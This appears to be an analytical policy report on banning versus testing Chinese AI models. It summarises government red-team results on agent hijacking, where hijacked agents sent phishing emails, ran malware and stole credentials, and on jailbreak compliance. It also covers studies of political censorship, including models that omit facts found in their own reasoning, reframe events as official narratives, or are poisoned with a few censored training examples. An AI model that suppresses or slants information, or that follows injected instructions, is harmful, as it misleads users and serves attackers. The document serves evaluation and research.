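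Supporters of origin bans can also argue that bans work faster than testing. A list of banned companies covers each new model on the day of its release, whereas testers have to start again. After R1's release, Italy, Taiwan and Australia acted within days or weeks, but the US government took 11 months to ban DeepSeek from military systems and 18 months to order its removal from civilian agencies. CAISI had tested R1 within a week, according to Remler, who was then working on AI diplomacy at the State Department, but the results stayed inside the government for months. Officials' indecision caused the delay, and it can slow a ban as easily as a test.

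### The case for testing first

Banning models by country of origin gives developers no reason to improve them. DeepSeek could spend heavily on making its models resist hijacking and still remain on the Pentagon's list, while Moonshot could neglect the problem without being added. A ban also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Remler adds that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments.

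Other countries can apply the same reasoning to American companies. If legal control by a foreign state is enough to exclude a model, a Chinese ministry has grounds to exclude Claude, and a German ministry may have to explain why it treats Claude more gently than DeepSeek. The German ministry could reasonably answer that Germany is America's ally and has less to fear from American demands than from Chinese ones, but that is a judgment about governments and isn't evidence about either model.

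MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, proposes managing the risk from Chinese models through the same mandatory safety testing that any other model would have to pass to reach the market.

Remler's proposal goes further, with three steps listed in order in its title: test, standardize, restrict. The government would test Chinese models quickly and publish the results, preferably with allies. The American and British governments have already assessed Kimi K3 jointly and published their findings within days. In *Red Lines*, he calls for the Commerce Department to publish a national security assessment within 72 hours of a major release. He estimates that a well-staffed testing body would cost about $60 million a year, including regular tests of Chinese models.

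The government would then work with American developers on a standard for trustworthy models, covering jailbreaks, hijacking, backdoors and "ideological alignment with a foreign adversary". Any model that passed, American or foreign, would count as safe. The standard would begin as voluntary guidance, which cloud companies and large customers might adopt. Government contracts could later require it, as happened with an earlier federal standard for protecting sensitive information.

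Restrictions would come last, through Commerce Department powers over foreign technology. Remler writes that the department could designate a single company, as it did with Kaspersky, or restrict a whole category of technology, as it did with Chinese connected vehicles in January 2025. For a category-wide restriction, test results would help determine which models, developers and uses the rule covered.

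This plan is better than Section 1532 in one important respect, because a developer could pass the standard by making a better model. But parts of the plan weaken that advantage. American developers would help write the standard that their Chinese competitors had to meet. A test for alignment with a foreign adversary would not catch a model that favoured Washington's account of events. And the Kaspersky route requires no test of behaviour, so officials could designate Moonshot even if Kimi passed every test.

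Remler also wants the United States to "go on offense" against China's AI developers, with tighter controls on chips and sanctions for distillation. A government may have good reasons to weaken a rival's industry, but doing so would give Chinese developers little reason to believe that passing the tests would help them. Allied governments might also wonder whether a poor result reflected the model's flaws or the US effort to weaken China's industry.

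The standard also assumes that testers can measure whether a model has a backdoor. They can report one if they find it, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, especially after only 72 hours of testing. A government that needs to act before it has good evidence could ban models by country of origin for a year, renewing the ban only if officials publish a reason. It could reserve permanent bans for hosted models and military systems, where the argument from state control is strongest, and use test results to decide all other cases.

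## What government tests of rival models found

Chinese developers publish few safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and could match published safety results to only 31 of them, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Just nine models had results published by launch. The companies may well have run other tests privately, but outsiders mostly depend on tests run by others.

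The US government's testing body, CAISI, has published at least six sets of results on Chinese models. It produced one of them with its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

| Published | Chinese models | What the testers covered |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Capability, cost, hijacking, jailbreaks, party narratives |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Capability, party narratives |
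| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Capability, cost |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Capability, hijacking, jailbreaks and refusals |
| July 2026 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Hacking skill |
| September 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking skill |

Because the subjects change from one report to the next, nobody can follow a single measure of alignment through the whole series.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek

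In 2025 CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* explains that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's own service. The results therefore apply to the models and not to DeepSeek's app.

In the hijacking test, agents built on R1-0528, which NIST calls DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on the American frontier models to follow the attacker's instructions. Hijacked agents sent simulated phishing emails, ran malware and stole their users' login details.

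A ratio of 12 could mean rates of 1% and 12% or rates of 8% and 96%, and a buyer would care a lot about the difference. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives some absolute figures. Agents built on V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijacking attempts, while the best American model never did, so the problem is not trivial in absolute terms.

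CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique to make overtly malicious requests. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%. TechRepublic reports a range of 5% to 12% for American models asked for help with things like phishing and malware. The jailbreaking result is probably the most damaging one for DeepSeek, because the gap is large and the requests were clearly malicious.

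To test for state narratives, CAISI asked the models 190 politically sensitive questions and checked the answers for particular Chinese Communist Party narratives it had flagged in advance. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many narratives that CAISI considered inaccurate or misleading as the American models did. Unlike counting successful hijackings, deciding which narratives are misleading takes political judgment, and in this test officials of a rival government made that judgment.

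The choice of American models also matters. GPT-5 and Opus 4 are closed models, which their developers run and can protect with extra filters, while gpt-oss is open-weight like DeepSeek's. NIST's headline comparisons on security treat the American models as a group, so they don't show how gpt-oss fared by itself. Its capability scores do appear separately, in a table that CAISI published with its later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. They are percentages of tasks solved:

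| Benchmark | GPT-5 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 83.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
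| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 93.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

DeepSeek V3.1 beat the open-weight American model on six of the eight benchmarks and lost only on hacking. The large American lead in this table comes from closed models, so a company that wanted to run a model on its own servers could not have gotten that lead by choosing an American one.

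### What changed with later models

Kimi K2 Thinking's agreement with party talking points was about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, which shows how much a political result can depend on the language of the question. Its score in Chinese was close to R1-0528's, and it agreed with very few talking points in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had enlarged its set of questions and flagged narratives since September, and warns against comparing these scores with the earlier ones.

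GLM-5.2 did far better against hijacking than the DeepSeek models had. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, with three ways of delivering them and four malicious goals. For each combination of delivery method and goal, it chose the attack that worked best against the model being tested on practice cases, then used it on new cases. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

A developer can train a model to resist public attacks, though, and an attacker can invent new ones. CAISI had concluded in its earlier technical work on hijacking that tests need to adapt for this reason, so it also used an automated system that kept devising attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted the attacks for more rounds than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test was narrower, covering only one malicious goal and one way of delivering the attack, but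 it is closer to what a determined attacker would do.

Whether GLM-5.2 refused to help with cyberattacks depended on how CAISI asked. CAISI wrote 30 requests, each with a clearly malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without saying that the purpose was malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than other Chinese models did, but much more often than American ones.

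These results show that two models from the same country can differ greatly in how easily an attacker can turn them against their users. A bank that judged all Chinese models by the 2025 report alone would have misjudged GLM-5.2. The results do not show that DeepSeek fixed anything, because DeepSeek and Z.ai are different companies.

### Skill is not alignment

Much of CAISI's more recent work measures the capabilities of Chinese models, but people easily mistake it for a test of their safety. Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, covers only capability and cost. CAISI found the model about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. According to DeepSeek's own figures, it was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

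CAISI's estimate comes from a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The model's chance of solving the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ−δ)), so it depends only on the gap between the two. CAISI fits these values to the test results and converts ability to a scale on which an extra 200 points triples the odds of success. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 had an even chance of solving.

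The eight-month estimate depends heavily on a few benchmarks. V4 scored one to five points higher than Opus 4.6 on one science test and all three mathematics tests, and it was close behind on another science test. It trailed by 14 to 17 points on a hacking test, a software test that CAISI keeps private, and a semi-private test of abstract reasoning. CAISI gave each subject equal weight, so the one abstract reasoning test counted as much as the three mathematics tests combined. CAISI also estimated V4's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

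The estimate may still be right. Developers may have trained on public benchmarks, deliberately or not, and both models score above 90% in mathematics, which leaves little room to show a difference. Private tests avoid the first problem, but neither DeepSeek nor a Chinese reader can check them, so the reader has to trust CAISI on the evidence most damaging to DeepSeek.

In July 2026, the British and American testers jointly tested Kimi K3's hacking skill. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in Chrome, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models that the testers did not name (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models gained full control of the target on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 did so on none.

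The testers also had K3 attack a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. K3 finished the attack once in ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the attack but not how reliably, because the result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network also had no defenders, and K3 faced no penalty for setting off alarms.

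The scores should be treated as approximate. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, which penalises a model that would have succeeded with more. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% on ExploitBench in the joint test, but 21.4% in a CAISI report dated two weeks earlier. A gap of a few points between two models may therefore mean very little, but K3's 44-point deficit is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

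K3's low hacking score is good news for potential victims, but it is not evidence about K3's alignment. The finding that bears on alignment is that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the hacking tasks. The testers had switched off the American models' extra filters to measure their full skill, so the 76.2% reflects an ability that filters in the public versions are supposed to block, while anyone who downloads K3 can use all of the ability behind its 32.2%. The less skilled model could therefore be more useful to a criminal.

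By September the gap in skill looked less reassuring. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, reports that CAISI judged Z.ai's GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government-backed technology agency, similarly found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

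Fasano and colleagues also found that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but never got past those of safeguarded Claude models. This result favors Anthropic, which sells Claude. But GLM-5.3's weights are public, so Z.ai or a university in Beijing could repeat the GLM-5.3 tests and publish any results that differ.

### Filters on one side only

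In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI tested the American models with the filters that their customers get, including separate programs that block dangerous requests or answers, but added no filters to the Chinese models. This difference affects how much the safeguard results show about alignment.

Suppose an American and a Chinese model each refuse 60 of 100 dangerous requests because of their training. If only the American model has a filter, which blocks 30 of the 40 requests the model would have answered, the test will record 10 failures for the American model and 40 for the Chinese one. The Chinese model would seem four times as bad, although the models themselves refuse equally often.

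CAISI's reason for this choice is sound but limited. A company that downloads GLM-5.2 gets no filter unless it adds one, so the test reproduces what that company would be running. CAISI also discloses the difference. The comparison suits someone choosing between Claude and a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. It is a poor test of whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because it mixes the country of origin with the difference between open and closed models.

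If jailbreaks worked on gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, about as often as on GLM-5.2 in the same tests, openness would be the better explanation for GLM-5.2's results. If they usually failed, the developers' training would be. But all the American models that CAISI lists for its GLM-5.2 safeguard tests are closed. This omission is more serious than any of the small uncertainties in the scores, because a judgment about country of origin requires comparing open-weight models from both countries.

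### How independent is CAISI?

According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025. When the DeepSeek results came out that September, he called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they made clear that "American AI dominates". The technical findings support the claim that the best American models lead DeepSeek, but not that American AI dominates in general, since DeepSeek's V3.1 beat the American model gpt-oss on most of the benchmarks in the table above.

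Politicians quickly used the report. Representative Darin LaHood told Axios he hoped it would bring more support from both parties for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices.

CAISI's instructions also use the word "adversary". They direct it to assess "U.S. and adversary AI systems" and to look for malign foreign influence in the adversaries' systems. The government has since renamed the body, and its current mission, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, also includes protecting American technology from burdensome foreign regulation and ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards. It therefore has to measure American and Chinese models fairly while promoting American industry, a conflict that Chinese developers can be expected to notice.

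A conflict of interest is a reason to check the work, but it doesn't show that the work is wrong. The published results have not always suited Lutnick's message. The agency's verdict on price shifted in DeepSeek's favour with V4, whose costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher than the closest American competitor's. The agency also reported GLM-5.2's clean record against public hijacking attacks, and the joint test of K3 weakened the more alarming claims about Chinese hacking ability. An agency merely writing propaganda would have had little reason to publish the price and hijacking results.

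CAISI also took care to run the Chinese models properly. It reproduced the developers' scores on a few public benchmarks to check its setup. For mathematics, it used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, without which GLM-5.2 would have scored 5% to 10% lower.

The harder objection is that CAISI could choose whichever benchmarks made Chinese models look worst. In the V4 report, CAISI says it committed to its overall set of benchmarks beforehand and did not select them by their results. This rules out the crudest kind of cherry-picking, and DeepSeek offers no such assurance for the comparison that CAISI disputes. But the set could still have been lopsided from the start, and CAISI could still choose which models to compare and whether a report covers hijacking or political content.

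Agreement from other testers would help more. In separate work on hacking skill, UK AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is somewhat smaller than the eight months CAISI found for V4 across all subjects. Britain and Japan have less at stake than the United States in whether OpenAI or DeepSeek wins a customer, but both are American allies, so their agreement would not settle the matter for a sceptic in China.

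### Every model gave way to someone

American and Chinese models differed only in degree in these tests. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. They succeeded at least once against every model.

A model can fail at least once even if attacks rarely work. The contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model, so if each attempt had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, a model would still have about an 85% chance of failing at least once. The result therefore shows that no country's models are immune, but it can't rank them. Ranking them requires comparing success rates, and CAISI found that the number of successful attacks differed sharply between models. More capable models were not consistently safer.

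In the contest, attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who can break the best-defended model may therefore be able to break many others with little extra effort, whoever built them.

According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, British testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined over two years, though some companies' safeguards were stronger than others'.

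### Tests by the Chinese state

In July 2026 Chinese authorities began building their own safety benchmark. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project that addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers, which users in any country would recognise as faults. If Chinese testers ran American models through the benchmark and published the scores, American readers could learn something from them, provided the testers also disclosed which versions they used and how Chinese models scored.

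China's existing review of AI services provides little basis for comparison because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there. The official advice to uninstall Anthropic's products is a warning rather than a comparative test. Anyone who objects to Lutnick's language should want both CAISI and Beijing to provide the rates behind their claims, the settings used, and results for domestic models under the same conditions.

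Chinese testers would also face a practical obstacle that CAISI does not. CAISI can download DeepSeek's weights and test them on its own servers without interference. A state laboratory in Beijing would have to reach Claude through a disguised account, and its thousands of automated questions would look like distillation, so it might get deliberately degraded answers. It could, however, download gpt-oss and test it with the kinds of attack that CAISI used on DeepSeek.

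## Whether models repeat their home country's politics

CAISI found that Chinese models repeat party narratives, but CAISI belongs to a rival government. University researchers who put similar questions to models from several countries largely confirmed that Chinese models' answers favor the Chinese government. Some also found that American models' answers are gentler on the Chinese government than their developers probably intended.

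### Refusals and false answers

For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. Four of the models were Chinese (BaiChuan, ChatGLM, Ernie Bot and DeepSeek) and five were American (versions of GPT and Llama). The questions came from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media.

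When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. The models differed less in how often their answers were completely wrong, meaning that they left out the key facts. This happened 8% to 22% of the time for the Chinese models and 6% to 10% for the GPT models. Some wrong answers were invented. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize winner whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

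A weak model might refuse or fail on any subject, so Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 less sensitive questions. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on those. They also found that models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the one between the two countries' models, so Chinese-language training text can't explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model they tested that predates China's 2023 content rules, refused least. This is consistent with the rules causing refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and one model is too little evidence to be sure.

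Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. They asked the models for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and varied only the place names, using Beijing and Shanghai, Washington and Atlanta, or two invented cities. The Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests set in China. They treated the American and invented cities about equally, so naming a real place did not by itself cause refusals.

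Chinese models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering would support the government. Research on Chinese social media has found the same priority among human censors, who tolerate many complaints but remove posts that could bring a crowd together.

The direct comparison between countries was less conclusive. Liu, Yu and colleagues measured how much more often each model refused harmful political requests than other harmful requests, and this difference was 18 percentage points larger for the Chinese models. But they tested only four models from each country, and 17 of the 70 ways to divide those eight models into two groups of four produce a gap at least that large. The evidence that Chinese models treat China as a special case is therefore much stronger than this study's evidence that they are more politically restrictive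 overall.

### The official version instead of a refusal

Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, collected 10,030 English questions that DeepSeek R1 censored but that three American models did not flag as harmful. In 97% of cases, R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China instead of refusing, after which the user would at least have known to look elsewhere. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that "the fact that Taiwan is part of China will never change".

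Naseh and colleagues kept only questions that R1 censored, so their collection can't show how often R1 censors. To measure this, they wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics.

Models often have the information they omit. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek rarely refused outright, but that sensitive material in its written reasoning was often missing from the final answer. Naseh and colleagues published an example from QwQ, an Alibaba model, in which the reasoning recounted the 1989 protests, the declaration of martial law and the deaths before the model told the user that it could not provide a summary.

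Newer models may refuse less and slant more. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, showed nine small open-weight models photographs of politically sensitive subjects, or named the subjects in text, and asked for a description. Seven of the models were Chinese. AI judges scored separately whether each answer was a refusal and whether it advanced the Chinese government's official narrative. Four of the models were successive generations of Qwen:

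| Model | Refused | Advanced the official narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% |

One answer in the study described a column of tanks on Beijing's Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade". A keyword search for refusals would miss that, and so would most users who didn't already know the picture.

The trend does not prove that Alibaba decided to replace refusals with propaganda. The four models differ in size and design, and the typical answer became about four times as long, which makes it more likely to include a slanted sentence. Newer models may also be better at recognising what a photograph shows. But the effect on someone who relies on the answer is the same whatever the cause.

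### Training data, fine-tuning or a filter

A model's political answers can come from its initial training text, from later fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples), or from a filter the developer adds to the hosted service. Filters are the easiest to identify because researchers can ask the official service and a downloaded copy the same question. Naseh and colleagues found that a downloaded copy of QwQ clearly refused only 13 of their 10,030 questions, while Alibaba's own website restricted the same model's answers much more. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot's service erase whole conversations.

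R1's censorship, by contrast, is in the weights. When R1 censors an answer, it usually skips the reasoning it writes before other answers, which suggests that DeepSeek fine-tuned it on stock replies. Skipping the reasoning does not seem to cause refusals by itself. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager et al., 2025) forced a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 to skip its reasoning on 100 requests, and the model refused only three.

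Fine-tuning of this kind takes little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 censored answers about Taiwan to 1,000 ordinary training examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model then gave censored answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. It also censored answers on sensitive subjects that the 30 examples had not mentioned.

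But distillation doesn't necessarily pass the behaviour on. DeepSeek made six smaller models by training Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples, and none of them censored more than 0.3% of the questions that R1 had censored. Probably very few of the samples touched on Chinese politics. A buyer therefore can't infer a model's politics from the fact that it descends from R1.

Training data is the hardest source to isolate, and it affects American models too. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched a large public collection of training text and matched 1.64% of its Chinese documents to articles that the Chinese state had scripted or promoted. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Only 12% of the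 matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still include most of the matched documents.

Waight and colleagues tested the effect of such text by training Meta's Llama 2 further on it. After 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese news on the same subjects and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects, so the additional Chinese text alone does not fully explain the change.

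Waight and colleagues could not repeat this experiment on GPT or Claude, whose training data is secret, so they asked those models the same questions in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time for GPT-4o and 88% for Claude Opus, and they replicated the pattern on newer models. These percentages measure how often the Chinese answer was more favourable, not by how much, so slightly softer criticism counts the same as open praise. Ahmed and colleagues, in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, used a neater comparison, between the simplified characters of mainland China and the traditional characters of Taiwan and Hong Kong. They also found signs of Chinese censorship in every model they tested, including Western ones.

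The pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison for 37 countries that are home to most speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more favourably GPT and Claude described its government in the local language compared with English. So an American model can repeat the politics of a country that has no power over the model's developer.

### What removing the censorship shows

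The American company Perplexity retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts covering about 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. Naseh and colleagues asked it their 10,030 questions and found no censored answers. This confirms that the censorship was trained into R1 and that an outside company could remove it.

R1-1776's answers were not more accurate, though. Naseh and colleagues also got the original R1 to answer, then had two OpenAI models judge which version's answer was more factual on 600 sampled questions. The judges chose the original R1 in 58% and 63% of cases. R1-1776 had, for instance, wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader of the 1989 protests. Training a model to stop refusing may teach it to make dramatic claims about repression whether or not they are true.

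Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency found that developers struggled to remove official guidance of opinion from Chinese models, which seems to conflict with Perplexity's success. The two findings may concern different behaviour. Retraining can target stock replies and refusals because they follow a recognisable pattern, but a slant in the choice of facts is harder to find, let alone remove.

### The same test for American and European models

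The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a test that treats American and Chinese models alike. The board, which rules on disputes about content on Meta's platforms, asked ten models in English to write protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. Half of the requests concerned places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities: Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey. The rest concerned Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. Refusals averaged 34% for the restrictive places and 14% for the others, but individual models varied a great deal:

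| Model | Country | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | United States | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | China | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | China | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | United States | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | United States | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | United States | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | United States | 0% | 0% |
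| Grok 4 Fast | United States | 0% | 0% |

The DeepSeek models ran on American cloud services with the extra filters off, so their refusals came from the weights. Yet they were no more protective of restrictive governments than several American models were. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model, refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping but wrote all five against Donald Trump, which is the opposite of home-country favouritism. The figures for restrictive governments combine five countries, so they can't show how much any model protects China in particular.

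American models' refusals did not always serve Beijing's interests, either. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 19 of 40 requests to criticise Taiwan's leaders and institutions, a much higher rate than for the other permissive places. Protecting Taiwan's president seems unlikely to serve China, so the refusals may just reflect caution about a tense subject. The board could not determine what caused any of these differences, and it warns that models' stated reasons for refusing are unreliable.

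*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied et al., 2025) asked 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models about political figures in the six official UN languages. It found refusals and omissions in all three groups, mostly tailored to the developer's domestic audience. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (Buyl et al., 2024) compared the moral judgments in models' descriptions of prominent people, and found that these judgments differed by region and language. American models also differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models built for foreign users differed from those built for domestic ones. "American politics" and "Chinese politics" are therefore rather coarse descriptions of the political views a model might express.

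Evidence on how models treat a rival's foreign policy is thinner. When Manor asked why America supports Ukraine, Mistral's answer focused on Europe and NATO and called Russia's invasion "brutal". DeepSeek and ChatGPT both included self-interested American motives, such as weakening a rival without risking American soldiers (DeepSeek) and benefits for American arms companies and oil exports (ChatGPT). DeepSeek also cited well-documented Russian war crimes and Russian "energy blackmail", which would be surprising if it simply repeated the views of a government friendly to Moscow. Manor reports only one answer from each model, and asking again might have produced different answers.

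Pan and Xu based their questions on Chinese politics, and Yang and colleagues chose their photographs the same way, so neither study could have detected an American model repeating the US government's positions. A test that could would ask every model about topics such as the case for invading Iraq in 2003 or civilian deaths from American drone strikes, and count how often the answers followed the US government's account. Until researchers run such a test on the same scale, the finding that Chinese models repeat more of their government's narratives partly reflects which government's narratives researchers have looked for.

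### Who decides what is neutral

Published answers show how much a scorer's own view can matter. R1's reply about Taiwan was in English, but switching languages made almost no difference. When Naseh and colleagues translated all 10,030 of their questions into Chinese, R1 censored all but about 43. When asked "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese, Llama 2, an American model, answered that it was. After Waight and colleagues trained it on 64,000 state-scripted articles, it answered the same question in Chinese by calling China a democratic country.

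R1's answer mixes different kinds of claims. Who governs Taiwan today is a matter of fact, and the correct answer is the same in Beijing and Washington, but who ought to govern it is disputed. A scorer who marks down one side's position in that dispute is taking the other side. Whether China is an autocracy is partly a question of fact and partly one of definition. Most political scientists would say that it is, but the Chinese Communist Party uses "people's democracy" to mean something other than competitive elections, so the answer depends on whose definition the scorer applies. A fair test would score the facts and report the disputed positions separately.

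Yang and colleagues' results show the practical consequences. The table gives the share of answers that advanced the Chinese government's narrative, according to their main judge, Claude Opus 4.7:

| Models | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Seven Chinese models | 7.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama (American) and Pixtral (French) | 1.6% | 6.4% |

A Western model asked in Chinese repeated the official narrative about as often as a Chinese model asked in English. The evidence for an effect of language is stronger than the evidence for an effect of country, because the language effect appeared in every model under both AI judges. Per model, Claude rated the Chinese models 3.2 times as likely as the others to advance the narrative, but GPT-5.5 and a panel of three human experts rated them 1.6 times as likely. With only nine models, the difference by country was not statistically significant.

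The experts agreed almost perfectly about what counted as a refusal (0.97 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement) but far less about what counted as the official narrative (0.39). Refusal counts are therefore much safer to compare across studies. They still need careful interpretation, because a politically sensitive question can also be dangerous to answer. Naseh and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high refused about 83% of an existing set of prompts about the Chinese Communist Party, many of which asked for something harmful. Using that set to measure Chinese censorship would count ordinary safety refusals as political ones.

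Naseh and colleagues treated o3-mini-high as a relatively unbiased reference, which is debatable. They found that the original R1, when it answered, agreed with o3-mini-high more often than R1-1776 did. This comparison measures closeness to an American model, so only readers who already trust OpenAI on China can treat it as a measure of neutrality.

Chinese law requires public AI services to keep certain political content from their users, and American law has no comparable duty to protect the president from criticism. This difference does not depend on the scorer, and the models' refusals are consistent with it. Chinese models are stricter about China than about other places, while Claude, Gemini and Llama wrote every flyer against Trump that the board asked for.

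### Which uses it affects

People who believe that a Chinese model carries its government's politics are right about subjects that the government censors, but American models are not free of those politics either, especially when they answer in Chinese. The belief is also a poor guide to how a Chinese model handles most work. Naseh and colleagues had R1 summarise and translate 1,965 articles that censors had deleted from the Chinese internet, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects, and saw no censorship. R1 would summarise an article about a banned event even when it refused to answer a question about that event. There is little evidence that a model's politics cause programmers much trouble, apart from reports that political words in a prompt can make DeepSeek's code less secure.

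The risk is greatest when people ask a model about something they don't already know, as students, journalists and users of AI search do. Unlike someone who asks about Liu Xiaobo to test a chatbot, a person who has never heard of him won't spot a false answer. Distrusting the developer may not protect that person either, as the labelling experiments suggested.

Politics can also interrupt work that seems unrelated to it. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for advice on visiting the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall and it refused, possibly because rocks nearby carry an inscription praising Mao Zedong. A travel company that builds on a Chinese model would benefit from testing it on Chinese destinations first. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an AI agent whose explanation of research into DeepSeek's censorship broke off with the message "An unknown error occurred", which an engineer reading the log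 would probably attribute to a network fault.

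## Whether unsafe behaviour differs by country

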